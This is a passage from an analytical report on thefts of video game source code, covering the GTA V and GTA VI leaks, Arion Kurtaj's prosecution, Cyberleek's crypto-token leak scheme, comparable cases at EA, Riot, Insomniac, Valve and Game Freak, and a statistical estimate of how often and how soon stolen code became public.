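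Reports from December 2023 state more clearly that people had been trading the code. Taylor-Hill, in *GTA 5 Source Code, GTA 6 Code, and Bully 2 Files Leaked*, wrote that it had been "changing hands in secret", and Gfinity Esports' *The entire GTA V source code leaks online* said that people had been sharing it on private Discord servers. The code was therefore in restricted circulation, as this report uses the term.

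Estimates of the code's price vary widely. Straw's *The GTA 5 Source Code Was Sold For Just $2,000* reports, based on leaked private messages, that modders bought the code for $2,000, tried to resell it for as much as $6,000, and lowered their price but still failed to sell it before one of them leaked it. Sportskeeda's *GTA 5 source code leak was reportedly an inside job* relays a February 2025 report that modders pooled €7,000 and paid it through an intermediary for a download link, which one of them leaked with its password about a month later. TechSpot mentions rumours of private sales at up to $50,000.

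Nobody has confirmed any of these sales. The stories in Straw and Sportskeeda are similar enough that they may describe the same purchase, with one of the prices wrong. Calling Sportskeeda's version an "inside job" is misleading because the modders, though reportedly hired by Rockstar, are said to have bought the stolen code from an outside contact, not copied it at work.

If the lower prices are right, the code had become much cheaper since September 2022, when Kurtaj wanted more than $10,000 for it. That would make sense, because the more people had the code, the more a buyer had to worry that one of them would undercut him or give it away.

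### Christmas Eve 2023

On 24 December 2023, links to the GTA V code appeared on Discord, Telegram and a dark-web site. A judge had sent Kurtaj to a secure hospital three days earlier. Abrams reported in BleepingComputer that the owner of a Telegram channel for GTA leaks, known as Phil, had posted the links with a screenshot of one of the folders. Phil added "#FreeArionKurtaj" and wrote that Kurtaj had "started all of this and ensured the leak would become public".

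In *Purported GTA 5 source code distributed on Telegram*, Shaikh interpreted the post as a kind of protest and said the code had first appeared on Phil's channel. But TechSpot relayed a fan account's claim that the public leak came from a link in a Discord message. Phil did not say in the tribute that he had leaked the code, so he may only have shared a link that was already public.

vx-underground, the malware collectors who had followed the CD Projekt auction, gave another explanation. They said they had talked on Discord to the leaker, who claimed to have received the code in August 2023 and to have released it because scammers were selling supposed copies to GTA V modders. The leaker also said the code had come out sooner than expected. If so, somebody was probably already planning a release when the judge sentenced Kurtaj, though the sentence may have brought it forward.

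When someone criticized the member of the buying group who leaked the code, he replied only that "GTA can burn", according to messages Straw saw. The group sventek spoke for, which had some of CD Projekt's code, later said it was also behind the GTA V leak.

These accounts may be about different people. A disappointed buyer could have leaked the link, after which anyone who had it could share it. Someone else could then have spread it to put swindlers out of business, and Phil could have shared it in honour of a friend.

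Rockstar did not respond to Abrams, who thought the files looked legitimate but could not verify them. SiliconANGLE's *GTA V source code allegedly leaked in a tribute* (2023) tried to authenticate the leak and failed. The leak was probably genuine, because a hoaxer would have had to invent a great deal. Besides the code, the files included an early map of GTA V, Rockstar employees' e-mail addresses, and material from *Bully 2* and *Midnight Club 5*, two games Rockstar never released.

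TechSpot described a quickly deleted Discord link and copies in group chats, which alone would show only restricted circulation. The dark-web site and the Telegram channel that Abrams described are better evidence that the code was publicly posted.

### Four gigabytes or two hundred?

The 4 GB file in circulation may have been only a small part of the rumoured 200 GB, though Taylor-Hill relayed claims that the code had leaked "in full". Both could be correct, because people use "source code" loosely to mean the code and everything a studio keeps with it.

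At forty characters a line, 4 GB of code would be a hundred million lines, far more than a game is likely to need. All of the code could therefore fit in the smaller file, and the rest of the 200 GB might be assets, tools and old versions. But the smaller file may still have been incomplete. Some of its space was taken up by other things, such as the early map, and even a large folder of code can lack a part the game needs to compile.

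Compiling the game from the file would be the best test, but neither TechSpot nor Abrams reported that anyone had done so. According to Straw, the leaker answered critics with "I'll just leak it fully then dude." This suggests that the first release was partial and that more might follow, but Insider Gaming had not verified the messages, and the leaker may not have meant it.

The 200 GB figure is only a rumour. It may be right, but there is no list of files to support it, just as there is none for the terabytes that Clark supposedly took from Nintendo.

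The main worry, as with *Half-Life 2*, was that people would use the code to make better cheats. Fans were at least as interested in what Rockstar had abandoned. According to TechSpot, the files indicated that Rockstar had planned several single-player expansions for GTA V, and one fan account said the company had cancelled eight.

### Did Kurtaj ever have the GTA VI code?

Calling the GTA VI code "withheld" assumes that Kurtaj copied it. He said on Slack and on the forum that he had. Security Affairs also reported that he shared screenshots of source code from both games. He evidently had a good deal of the GTA V code, so he had presumably reached at least one place where Rockstar stored code in bulk. Gfinity Esports' *Infamous GTA 6 Leaker in Prison Says the Game’s Source Code Is "Somewhere"* cites reports that he followed links from Slack to development servers.

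There are also reasons for doubt. In September 2022 Insider Gaming had seen evidence only for GTA V. Programmers often paste code into chats when they want help, so the intruder could have found enough for a screenshot without accessing the repository. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Rockstar said that the intruder downloaded confidential information "including early development footage", but it did not mention code. The word "including" means the statement could also cover code, and Rockstar had good reason not to list what it had lost while it was facing an extortion attempt.

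In December 2023, some GTA VI code written in Python surfaced alongside the GTA V files. A reader commenting on Taylor-Hill's article described it as very basic code for processing animation files. If that is right, it was one of the studio's tools, and Kurtaj could have taken it without having any of the code that runs the game.

At least some GTA VI code therefore probably left Rockstar. It is unclear whether the hacker took and withheld most of the code, because almost all the evidence that he had it comes from someone who was using it as a threat.

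Kurtaj seemed to return to the subject in early 2026, while in custody. Insider Gaming reported a conversation posted on X by the fan account videotechuk_, in which someone called Omar suggested that GTA VI was "out somewhere too". Kurtaj supposedly replied "Definitely somewhere" and asked whether the source code had leaked. When told that GTA V's code had leaked but GTA VI's had not, he wrote, "Interesting. No further comment on that matter."

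The conversation may be real, since Kurtaj later pleaded guilty to having a mobile phone in prison and so could have sent messages. Screen Rant's *GTA 6 Source Code Stolen, Claims Jailed Rockstar Hacker* doesn't confirm the story, because it relies on the same fan account. It also says the messages were on WhatsApp, while Insider Gaming mentions Snapchat. Insider Gaming also gets Kurtaj's sentence partly wrong. It says he received a youth rehabilitation order, but that order went to a 17-year-old accomplice, according to The Star's *Teen who leaked ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023).

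Even if Kurtaj wrote every word, the messages add little. He did not say who had the code, how much of it there was, or how he knew. He had been locked up for more than two years and was asking an outsider for news. He might have been hinting that a friend had a copy, or enjoying the attention.

A different hacker, CyberLeek, was releasing GTA VI material in 2026. Notebookcheck's *GTA 6 hacker CyberLeek wants six figures for access* (2026) describes an attempt to sell advertising around it. New GTA VI files therefore don't show that anyone has released the files Kurtaj took.

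### From a hospital order to a prison sentence

The courts dealt with Kurtaj twice. Most of the dates below come from Markovic, Xinhua and Inquisitr.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Police arrest Kurtaj, who is already on bail |
| August 2023 | A jury finds that he carried out the hacks |
| 21 December 2023 | A judge makes a hospital order with no end date |
| 2025 | A medical assessment finds him fit to enter pleas |
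| January 2026 | A court rules that the order can end, and he moves to prison |
| 16 November 2026 | He pleads guilty to six offences |
| 23 November 2026 | A judge sentences him to seven years, and he leaves custody the same day |

Doctors had found Kurtaj unfit to stand trial in 2023 because of his autism. The jury therefore decided only whether he had done what prosecutors alleged, and did not convict him. According to City of London Police, the jury found that he had committed acts of computer misuse, fraud and blackmail. The Star reported that the judge thought he was still fixated on hacking and likely to reoffend, and that other hackers might entice him into it.

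The hospital order, which some news sites called a life sentence, had no end date, but a court could end it if his condition changed. A court did so after about two years, and prosecutors then revived the original charges.

The Express Tribune's *UK 'Grand Theft Auto VI' hacker gets 7-year sentence* (2026) lists Rockstar, Uber, Revolut and the phone company BT/EE as the victims covered by Kurtaj's guilty pleas. Four of the six offences were computer misuse, one was fraud, and one was having a phone in prison. The judge began at nine years and took off two for the time Kurtaj had spent in hospital. Because of the time he had already served, he was released on licence, serving the rest of his sentence under supervision, and can be sent back to prison if he breaks the conditions.

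Prosecutors left seven other charges on file, which means they cannot pursue them without a court's permission. The guilty pleas do not include blackmail, so the blackmail allegations are presumably among the seven. A full trial of the threat to Rockstar might have examined whether Kurtaj had the GTA VI code, which nobody had to prove to convict him of breaking in.

### What the arrest stopped

By 28 September 2022, ten days after he posted the clips, Kurtaj had appeared before a youth court in London and pleaded not guilty. Police arrested him much faster than in the *Half-Life 2* case, where they took seven months to reach Gembe, but the footage was already on YouTube and Twitter.

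Kurtaj's arrest did not keep the GTA V code private. If he sent files to others on the day of the leak, as Insider Gaming believed, copies were already beyond the reach of the police when they arrested him. The arrest may have delayed the release, since he had threatened to start publishing within a day and no longer could. The people who still had the code hoped to make money from it, or at least recover what they had paid, which for a while gave them a reason not to publish it.

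The GTA VI code is the only stolen material that Kurtaj's arrest might have kept from the public. He had refused to sell it, so he may have been the only person with a copy. Insurance Journal describes his hacking that September as a solo spree, but the staff of GTAForums thought that two people had been using his account, and TechSpot says that a younger teenager took part in the Rockstar attack. If he did have an accomplice, that person could have kept a copy.

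If anyone outside Rockstar has the full GTA VI code, they have kept quiet for more than four years about one of the most sought-after files in gaming, while modders were haggling over the GTA V code for a few thousand dollars. That is possible, since some of the people who held Nintendo's files were similarly patient. More likely, nobody outside Rockstar has anything close to the full code, either because Kurtaj's arrest stopped it from spreading or because he was bluffing. The police presumably know what was on his devices, but they have not said.

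The code would be less useful now. A leak in 2022 would have revealed how an unreleased game worked, but people can now buy the game, and the files are from an early version of it. After the sentencing, the BBC reported that a court had banned Kurtaj from Telegram and Discord for five years. The police said only that they would apply for an order restricting his activities. By then, the GTA V code had been circulating on both services for almost three years.

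## Do other thefts from game companies follow the same patterns?

Other thefts mostly follow the same patterns. The people who stole from Electronic Arts and Insomniac Games tried to sell the files and gave them away when they weren't paid, much as CD Projekt's attackers eventually did. Like Nintendo's code, Valve's stayed with a few people for about two years before somebody posted it. The main exception is Riot Games, whose code was put up for auction in January 2023 but has had no known full public release. In 2026 a hacker calling itself Cyberleek publicly released a build of GTA VI, but not its source code.

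### Electronic Arts: no buyer at $28 million

On 10 June 2021 Vice reported that hackers had taken 780 GB of data from Electronic Arts (EA), including source code for the football game *FIFA 21* and for Frostbite, the engine, or shared software, that EA uses to build many of its games. EA confirmed the intrusion and said the hackers had taken "a limited amount of game source code and related tools" but had not reached any player data.

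The hackers told Vice that they had paid $10 for a stolen cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in, and used it to enter EA's Slack. There they told IT support that they had lost a phone at a party and needed a new login code. Fifteen months later, Kurtaj also used the staff chat at Rockstar.

The hackers asked for $28 million. According to The Record, nobody paid it, because criminals on the forums wanted personal and financial data more than a football game's code. The hackers then tried to extort EA, and on 14 July they released 1.3 GB of the *FIFA* code to show that they were serious. EA did not pay, and on 26 July the hackers posted the whole collection on a criminal forum. It soon spread as a torrent.

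That was about six and a half weeks after the theft came to light, so the lag was at least that long. Earlier the same year, CD Projekt's attackers had also released a free sample and asked a very high price, with no confirmed buyer. But they password-protected the files and charged for the passwords for years, while EA's attackers gave up within a single summer. They may have had less reason to wait, since EA released a new *FIFA* every autumn and the stolen version would soon be replaced.

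### Riot Games: an auction and then silence

Riot Games, the developer of *League of Legends*, announced on 20 January 2023 that an attacker had tricked its staff and got into its development systems. Four days later it confirmed that the attacker had stolen source code for *League*, the related game *Teamfight Tactics*, and an older anti-cheat program. Riot had received a ransom demand by email and said it would not pay.

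Vice published the ransom note, in which the attackers demanded $10 million. In return, they promised to delete the code, guarantee that it would never become public, and explain how they had broken in. Riot had no way to verify the first two promises, a common problem in data extortion. BleepingComputer then found someone auctioning the *League* code and the anti-cheat program from $1 million, or the anti-cheat program alone for $500,000. As evidence, the seller provided a list of file names covering about 72 GB.

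This resembles the EA case, except that the price was lower and no public dump is known to have followed. A cheat-maker may have bought the code and kept it private to preserve the advantage, or the seller may have found no buyer and lost interest. No public evidence favors either explanation.

Riot said that any exposure of source code makes new cheats more likely, and it warned players that the stolen code contained experimental features that might never appear in the games. The break-in also delayed its updates. In 2024 Riot replaced the old anti-cheat program in *League* with a newer one, so the stolen code for the old program has probably lost most of its value.

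### Insomniac: a deadline the thieves kept

The Rhysida ransomware gang listed Insomniac Games, the Sony studio behind *Marvel's Spider-Man*, on its extortion site on 12 December 2023. It set a one-week deadline and invited bids for the data starting at 50 bitcoin, then about $2 million. When the deadline passed, it published about 1.67 terabytes of data in more than 1.3 million files.

The gang described this as 98% of what it had and said it had uploaded the data it had not sold, which implied that somebody had bought the other 2%. There is no more evidence for that buyer than for the supposed buyer of CD Projekt's data, and a gang that wants its next victim to pay has a reason to invent a buyer.

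Insomniac confirmed that the thieves had taken personal information about its staff and early material from *Marvel's Wolverine*, which was years from release. Press coverage focused on an unfinished build of that game, the studio's plans for the next decade and employees' passports. Fans later used leaked files to make an unofficial PC version of *Spider-Man 2*. The case is good evidence about what extortionists do when a deadline passes, but weaker evidence about source code.

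The delay was short because Rhysida had set it in advance. As a ransomware group with an extortion site, Rhysida needed other victims to believe its deadlines, while the EA hackers had no such reputation to protect.

### Valve again, and Pokémon again

On 22 April 2020, code from 2017 and 2018 for two Valve games, *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* and *Team Fortress 2*, appeared on 4chan and as a torrent. Players feared that attackers would use it to take over the computers of people who joined a game, and some fans who ran their own *Team Fortress 2* servers shut them down.

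Valve said that the *Counter-Strike* code was a reposting of a limited set it had released to partners in late 2017, which had first leaked in 2018. It said it had found no reason for players to be alarmed, but recommended playing on its official servers. If Valve was right, the code leaked from a partner's copy this time, not through a break-in to Valve's network, and circulated among a limited group for about two years before it became public.

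Tyler McVicker, who ran a YouTube channel about Valve and whom some fans blamed for the leak, denied posting the code. He said it came from someone who held a grudge against a group of modders after being thrown out of it. McVicker was defending himself, so his account needs some caution, but it resembles the quarrel over Ganix. In both cases a handful of enthusiasts kept the code private until they fell out. The release of Nintendo's files in July 2020 came only three months after the Valve leak.

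Game Freak, which makes the main Pokémon games, said in October 2024 that an intruder had entered its servers that August and obtained 2,606 items of personal information, mostly the names and work e-mail addresses of current and former staff. Around the same time, people began posting unused designs, internal documents, plans for unannounced games and what was reported to be source code for several older games on 4chan, Discord and X. Game Freak's statement covered the personal data but did not confirm that the other material was authentic.

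The lag was about two months. No demand or sale is known. More material, said to be from the same theft, surfaced in October 2025, so whoever held it had not released everything at once. In April 2025, Nintendo asked a California court to make Discord identify a user called GameFreakOUT, whom it accused of posting the files. Take-Two later tried the same approach against Cyberleek.

### Looking for code that never came out

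Public leaks make the news, but thefts in which the code never becomes public are hard to find because the company may not disclose them.

One such theft is known mainly from American prosecutors' account of it. In 2014 the Department of Justice charged four members of a group of young hackers who had spent three years inside the networks of Microsoft, Valve, Epic Games and others. They had taken source code, unreleased games and the technical specifications of the Xbox One before it went on sale. Prosecutors valued the stolen material at more than $100 million, a figure as hard to check as Valve's $250 million. An unfinished build of Epic's *Gears of War 3* leaked in 2011, but the source code seems never to have been released publicly on the scale of the Nintendo or EA leaks. The hackers were enthusiasts who traded among themselves, and the FBI caught them before any falling-out could lead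 to a larger leak.

CD Projekt had also faced extortion in June 2017, when it announced that someone had obtained internal files, including early design documents for *Cyberpunk 2077*, and was demanding a ransom. The company refused and told fans that anything that appeared would be out of date. No large release followed. The files were documents, not code, and the game was three years from release, so there may have been little worth publishing. Still, the 2021 thieves had a precedent in which CD Projekt refused to pay and apparently suffered little harm.

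### Cyberleek's campaign against GTA VI

In the third week of August 2026, videos of the unreleased GTA VI began to appear on a website run by Cyberleek, which may be one person or several. The first clips showed driving and basketball. By 22 August, according to GAMINGbible's *Prolific GTA 6 leaker threatens to drop entire playable build* (2026), the group was reportedly sharing a full build among its members. It threatened to release the build and reveal the story's ending unless Rockstar met its demands about physical copies of the game, which was to be sold only as a download.

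Rockstar confirmed the leak on 26 August, the day before it was due to show the game on Netflix. The company called the leak of gameplay videos "heartbreaking for our team" (Luke, 2026, *Rockstar addresses "heartbreaking" GTA 6 leaks in statement ahead of Netflix showing*). The statement made it much less likely that the leak was a marketing stunt, as some fans had suspected. It was not publicly known how Cyberleek had obtained the game.

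#### A ransom paid by the audience

In October, Cyberleek demanded a disc release and a public apology. Cluley, in *GTA 6 leaker threatens to release full playable version of game*, notes that Cyberleek, oddly, sought money from fans rather than from Rockstar. It asked them to buy its own cryptocurrency token and promised to release the full game once the token's market capitalisation reached $30 million.

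Market capitalisation is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens, so it can reach $30 million after buyers have put in far less. A creator who has kept a large share of the tokens can sell while the price is high. Unlike bidders in an auction for a private copy, each buyer was helping to pay for a leak that everyone would get, and perhaps hoping to sell the tokens at a profit in the meantime.

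Cyberleek also offered smaller leaks as its cryptocurrency reached lower milestones. The list in Parreno's *Cyberleek Makes A Milestone Roadmap To Their Crypto Reaching $ 30 Million* (2026) starts with a clip of a miniature tank at $5 million, followed by a police shootout at $13 million and a collision of two trains at $25 million, and ends with a "Full 200+GB playable build". Paying fans could already vote on what leaked next, according to VGC's *Cyberleek claims to release development build of GTA 6* (2026).

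Cyberleek said doubters could ask for particular scenes as proof that it had the whole game. About 25 minutes of new footage came out shortly before the October threat, and Eurogamer thought it looked legitimate. In another video, the camera moved around a model of Lucia, one of the two main characters. Ordinary players usually can't do this, so Cyberleek was probably running a developer's build or had files from one.

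VGC reports that Cyberleek claimed to be acting for consumers' rights while it "enriched themselves greatly". Stop Killing Games, a campaign to keep games playable after their publishers drop them, might have been a natural ally, but in August it told people, "Do not send these people your money". Cyberleek's later conduct also suggests that money came first, or at least that the disc demand was not the only thing holding the build back. The token price was the condition it kept adjusting, and although Rockstar announced no disc, the full game did not come out before launch, when it would have done the most damage.

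#### Take-Two goes to court

Take-Two tried to find out who was responsible. GamesRadar+'s *To "obtain the identity" of GTA 6 leaker, Rockstar parent Take-Two subpoenas* reported that it was using subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence, to seek records about certain accounts from Microsoft and Discord. A federal court in New York allowed the Discord subpoena within days, according to Parreno's *Cyberleek Down* (2026).

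Take-Two had a harder time knowing whose records to request. The court also approved a subpoena to X for an account in Cyberleek's name, and Take-Two used its Microsoft subpoena to pursue a OneDrive account. But Parreno (2026), in *Take-Two's GTA 6 Subpoenas On Twitter And Microsoft Have Been Granted*, reports that Cyberleek denied having any account on X. The X user may have been an impostor who fooled fans. Identifying people who spread the clips could help Take-Two get the clips removed, but it would not necessarily lead to the person with the build.

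The website ran on a decentralised network, in which many separately run computers, called nodes, can serve the same pages, so a block by one node doesn't stop the others. On 24 August visitors got a message saying that "this node's content policy" blocked the site, and the leaked videos had also disappeared from Twitter. Parreno wondered whether the leaks were over, but noted that Cyberleek was already making mirrors, or copies at other addresses. The site was still publishing in November.

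#### Everything except one file

GTA VI went on sale on 19 November. That evening Cyberleek posted a link titled "XBOX BUILD 1.0.2.1 (NOV 2026)" and said the full build was being released by torrent, except for the main executable, which starts the game. *Cyberleek drops what they claim is a near-complete GTA 6 Xbox build* (Park, 2026) put the size at around 200 GB. Cyberleek said the executable would follow on 23 November, or sooner if the token reached $15 million, which was half the original target according to *GTA 6 Leaker Drops Full Xbox Build Minus One File* (Velasco, 2026).

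Cyberleek held back the executable to get people to pay, as HelloKitty, the gang behind the CD Projekt theft, had done with the archive passwords. HelloKitty could keep waiting for customers, but Cyberleek had promised to release the file on a set date however the token performed, so people had no reason to pay unless they wanted it a few days early.

The halved target suggests that the scheme was not going well. By the time of the torrent, console owners could buy the real game, but Cyberleek could still offer a PC version, which Rockstar had not announced.

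vx-underground, which had followed the CD Projekt and GTA V leaks, opened the torrent and found real assets from the game. Gamereactor's *Cyberleak's leaked GTA 6 build runs into a wall* (2026) reproduces this finding. Parreno's *Cyberleek Is Leaking GTA 6's XBOX Build* (2026) cites two people on X, one who said that other files were missing besides the executable and one who thought the build was older than the game on sale.

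Take-Two confirmed that stolen files had become public in a copyright notice to GitHub on 24 November, quoted in Output Lag's *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026). The notice referred to "stolen game files from an Xbox Series build" and dated their public distribution to 20 November, a day later than the first reports. Companies rarely confirm a leak this plainly; Nintendo, for example, never authenticated the files taken from it.

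A build from November can't be the one that Cyberleek was showing off in August, and Cyberleek itself wrote that it was an Xbox build "this time", not a PC build. Cyberleek may have kept its access to Rockstar or a partner all autumn. Or it may have lost the earlier build, or never had all of it, and taken the Xbox files from somewhere in the chain that delivers a finished game to players. Screenshots of the files appeared to show a development build, and the observation that it was older than the version on sale also suggests this. Take-Two has not said how the files got out. If the November label is accurate, the files became public within about three weeks of being made, but no full copy of the build promised in August is known to have appeared.

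#### After the countdown

Cyberleek released the executable on 23 November, as promised, with a message that passed "the torch" to the people trying to make the game run on a PC, according to GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 PC version is close, modders say after Cyberleek releases executable*. The file came out on the last day of the countdown, so the token had probably not reached $15 million.

An Xbox executable does not run on a PC by itself. Cyberleek had predicted that fans would have the game "emulated inside a week", but Gamereactor doubted this because no working emulator for the Xbox Series consoles existed. The alternative was recompilation, in which programmers convert the console version's instructions into a program that runs directly on a PC and write replacements for the functions that the Xbox would normally supply, such as drawing the picture and playing sound. Gamereactor expected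 recompilation to be much slower.

Leonida, an unofficial project to port GTA 6 to PC, written partly by Anthropic's AI model Claude, had been in preparation since 21 November. Within hours of the executable's release, its developers wrote, "The game almost boots. Black screen, audio cuts off." By the next day, five days after the torrent, a video appeared to show the whole opening sequence running on a PC, according to GamesRadar+'s *Unofficial GTA 6 PC port scrapped*. Running the opening is still a long way from letting people play through the game.

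The project's Discord server then disappeared. It had nearly 180,000 members, according to Free Press Journal's *GTA 6 Unofficial PC Version Taken Down*. The lead developer blamed Rockstar for the server's disappearance and quit, saying he was 15 and tired of grown men complaining to him. GitHub disabled the project's repository and every copy that other users had made of it, 3,007 in all. It can do this when the original and its copies total more than 100 repositories and the rights holder says the copies infringe as much as the original.

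Leonida said that it contained no part of the game and that users had to bring their own files. Take-Two called this "intentionally misleading". Output Lag explains that Take-Two thought these files would obviously be the leaked ones, since the project appeared one day after the leak and worked with no other game. Take-Two has a point, but if Leonida told the truth about its contents, the notice removed 3,007 copies of a tool that contained none of the stolen game.

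None of this made GTA VI's source code public. The torrent held a build and its assets, and recompiling a build does not recover its source code. Cyberleek is not known to have released any source code.

### Two cases that can't be counted yet

Warhorse Studios, the Czech developer of *Kingdom Come: Deliverance*, suffered an intrusion in October 2026 whose outcome is still unknown. It is too early to count it as a theft in which the code stayed private. EA's code took more than six weeks to become public and Game Freak's took about two months, so the lack of a leak by early December is only weak evidence that none will follow.

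Reports of a 12-terabyte archive of Valve material also appeared in August 2026. It is unclear how the archive was obtained or whether it contains source code. As with Nintendo's missing terabytes, its size is a poor guide to its contents. The table does not include the archive.

When the date of a theft is unknown, the lag in the table runs from the day the theft came to light, so the true lag was longer.

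| Came to light | Victim | Material taken | Demand or attempted sale | What became public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, in an indictment | Microsoft, Epic, Valve and others | Source code, unreleased games, Xbox One specifications | Some private trading | An unfinished *Gears of War 3*; no large release of code known | None for most of the code |
| June 2017 | CD Projekt | Early *Cyberpunk 2077* documents, no code known | Ransom, refused | No large release known | None |
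| April 2020 | Valve, through a partner's copy | *Counter-Strike* and *Team Fortress 2* code | None known | The code | About two years after it first leaked |
| June 2021 | Electronic Arts | *FIFA 21* and Frostbite code | Sale at $28 million, then extortion | The whole collection | At least six and a half weeks |
| January 2023 | Riot Games | *League of Legends*, *Teamfight Tactics* and anti-cheat code | $10 million ransom, then an auction from $1 million | No full release known | None so far |
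| December 2023 | Insomniac Games | Builds, documents, staff records | Auction from 50 bitcoin | 98% of the files, by the gang's count | At least a week |
| October 2024 | Game Freak | Staff data and, reportedly, code, art and plans | None known | Large batches, with more a year later | About two months |
| August 2026 | Rockstar (Cyberleek) | Footage and an Xbox build, no source code known | Discs, an apology and a rising token price | Footage in August, the build in November | Unknown for the footage; probably under a month for the build |
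| October 2026 | Warhorse Studios | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Too early to say |

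## How often did stolen game code become public, and how soon?

In two of the five main cases, the bulk of the stolen code was public within 90 days of the theft. In all five, a substantial part eventually became public, though Rockstar's case barely qualifies. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, and both proportions are probably too high because people hear about the thefts that end in a public leak.

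### The rules

Anyone counting leaks has to make choices that can change the result. The count here follows six rules.

1. One break-in at one company is one case, however many games the thief took.
2. The lag starts on the best available date for the copying or, failing that, on the day the theft came to light.
3. The lag ends on the first day the code was publicly posted. A private sale or a locked archive does not end it.
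4. Only source code counts, not footage, builds, artwork or e-mails.
5. The *main body* is most of the source code that the thief is reliably known to have had. A *substantial part* is at least a large share of one game's code, so a few screenshots or scripts are not enough.
6. The victim does not have to confirm the leak if the files would be very hard to fake.

The fourth rule affects how Rockstar is classified. If footage counted, Rockstar would be included in the 90-day count, which would rise to three of five.

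The third rule matters for CD Projekt. The gang's torrent of locked archives was dated 13 March 2021, 33 days after the company discovered the attack, so counting locked files would also add a case. Reports disagree about the price of the password. VGC's *CD Projekt warns leaked stolen data may include employee details* cites a text file, posted on a games forum, that listed it at $10. Gamepressure's *The Biggest Leaks in Gaming History* gives $10,000, as most accounts do. The lower figure is probably an error, since the gang had recently wanted $1 million. If it was right, though, the code was effectively public, because almost anyone could afford the password.

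### The five cases

| Theft | Code copied | Main body public | Lag | Within 90 days? | Substantial part ever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Half-Life 2* | About 19 September 2003 | 1–2 October 2003 | About 13 days | Yes | Yes |
| Nintendo | From March 2018 | April to July 2020 | 25 to 28 months | No | Yes |
| CD Projekt | By 8 February 2021 | Between June 2021 and April 2024 | About 4 to 38 months | No | Yes |
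| Twitch | By 4 October 2021 | 6 October 2021 | About 2 days | Yes | Yes |
| Rockstar | September 2022 | 24 December 2023, for GTA V | About 15 months | No | Yes, for GTA V |

The two short lags depend on when the thieves copied the code. Gembe was in Valve's network for months, and if he took the code before July 2003, the *Half-Life 2* lag would exceed the 90-day limit. But the only recorded date for the copying is the one Newell gave, 19 September. The Twitch thief may also have started copying well before that last Monday.

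The CD Projekt case falls outside the time limit even on the earliest plausible date for the code becoming public. On 4 June, 116 days after the company discovered the attack, Kaser (2021) still doubted in *CD Projekt Red’s Stolen Source Codes Supposedly Leaked Online* that just anyone could get the files.

Two of the five lags are shorter than 90 days, and any other limit between two weeks and almost four months would give the same count, because no lag falls in that range. The median lag depends on when CD Projekt's code became public. It is 15 months if that happened in April 2024, but only about four months if it happened in June 2021.

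Rockstar is the hardest case to classify. The few GTA V files that came out with the footage were not enough to count as the code becoming public. The December 2023 release counts here because it was probably genuine and, even if incomplete, probably contained a large share of the game's code. Someone stricter could reasonably exclude it, which would make the eventual count four of five.

### Other ways of counting

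The table shows how the counts change under different rules. The intervals are exact 95% binomial intervals, explained below.

| Way of counting | Public within 90 days | 95% interval | Substantial part ever public | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five thefts, as above | 2 of 5 | 5–85% | 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| Rejecting the GTA V release | 2 of 5 | 5–85% | 4 of 5 | 28–99% |
| Dropping Twitch | 1 of 4 | 1–81% | 4 of 4 | 40–100% |
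| Counting *Gwent* separately | 3 of 6 | 12–88% | 6 of 6 | 54–100% |
| Counting GTA V and GTA VI separately | 2 of 6 | 4–78% | 5 of 6 | 36–99.6% |
| Making both splits | 3 of 7 | 10–82% | 6 of 7 | 42–99.6% |

Excluding Twitch from the count is reasonable if the question is strictly about games, and it halves the number of quick leaks. Counting *Gwent* separately adds one quick leak, because the thieves released its code for free almost immediately.

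Counting GTA VI separately adds a theft from which only fragments of code have become public. If Kurtaj never had the rest of the code, GTA VI should not be counted.

Counting games stolen in the same theft as separate cases also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The same people decided what to do with the code for *Gwent* and *The Witcher 3*, so counting both games would count one gang's behaviour twice.

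### How little five cases can establish

A 95% binomial interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a count. The simplest case is five of five. If each theft independently has a probability *p* of becoming public, the chance that all five do is *p*⁵. That chance is 2.5% when *p* is about 48%, and smaller at any lower rate, so the interval goes from 48% to 100%.

Two of the five thefts led to public leaks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3% to 85.3% for the true rate. At the lower limit, two or more public leaks in five thefts would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, two or fewer would be just as rare. Public leaks could therefore be rare or usual after a theft. Measuring a rate of 40% to within ten percentage points either way would take about a hundred independent thefts, and there is no public record of that many.

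Even these wide intervals are valid only for a random sample of all thefts of game code, but the five cases are included here because they are famous and well documented. They may not be independent either, since sventek's group had some of CD Projekt's code and claimed to be behind the GTA V leak.

The other known thefts of source code add a little evidence. Five cases remain after excluding stolen footage, builds and documents, which rules out Cyberleek, CD Projekt's 2017 break-in and, for the most part, Insomniac.

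- Electronic Arts counts as public within 90 days, because the hackers released everything 46 days after the theft came to light. If they took the code before 27 April 2021, it misses the limit.
- Game Freak also counts as public within 90 days, if the code that appeared after about two months was real.
- Valve's *Counter-Strike* and *Team Fortress 2* code came out eventually, about two years after it first leaked.
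- Riot's code has not come out.
- Most of the code taken by the hackers indicted in 2014 has not come out either.

The stolen code became public within 90 days in four of ten cases (interval 12% to 74%) and eventually in eight of ten (44% to 97%). The count of ten depends on some arbitrary choices. For example, the 2014 indictment covers several companies but is counted as one case. Counting just Microsoft, Valve and Epic as separate cases would lower the eventual figure to eight of twelve.

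### Code that is private today may not stay private

By the end of 2022, the stolen code had become public in four of the five main cases, while the GTA V code was still in private hands. A year later, it had become public in all five, although there had been no new theft. In 2019, Nintendo's code would have seemed likely to stay private.

Classifying CD Projekt's stolen code as "sold" in February 2021 would also have been premature, because the classification would have needed revising within months.

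These errors all make the count too low. Public code can't become private again, so for any fixed list of thefts, the number whose code became public can only rise. Statisticians call a case *censored* when someone has watched it for a certain time without seeing the event, which may still happen.

A fixed period such as 90 days avoids the problem as long as every case is at least that old, but the Warhorse case is more recent. *『キングダムカム』開発スタジオがサイバー攻撃被害* (焦生肉, 2026) reported in late October that the studio was still investigating the cyberattack and not taking questions, while fans worried about leaks from its next *Kingdom Come* game and a *Lord of the Rings* project. Even if the attackers took code, the 90 days will not end until January 2027.

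Riot's code has stayed out of public view for almost four years, longer than any lag between theft and publication in the five main cases. That is some reason to think it will stay private, but the list of lags leaves out stolen code that hasn't been published yet, so it makes long waits look rarer than they are.

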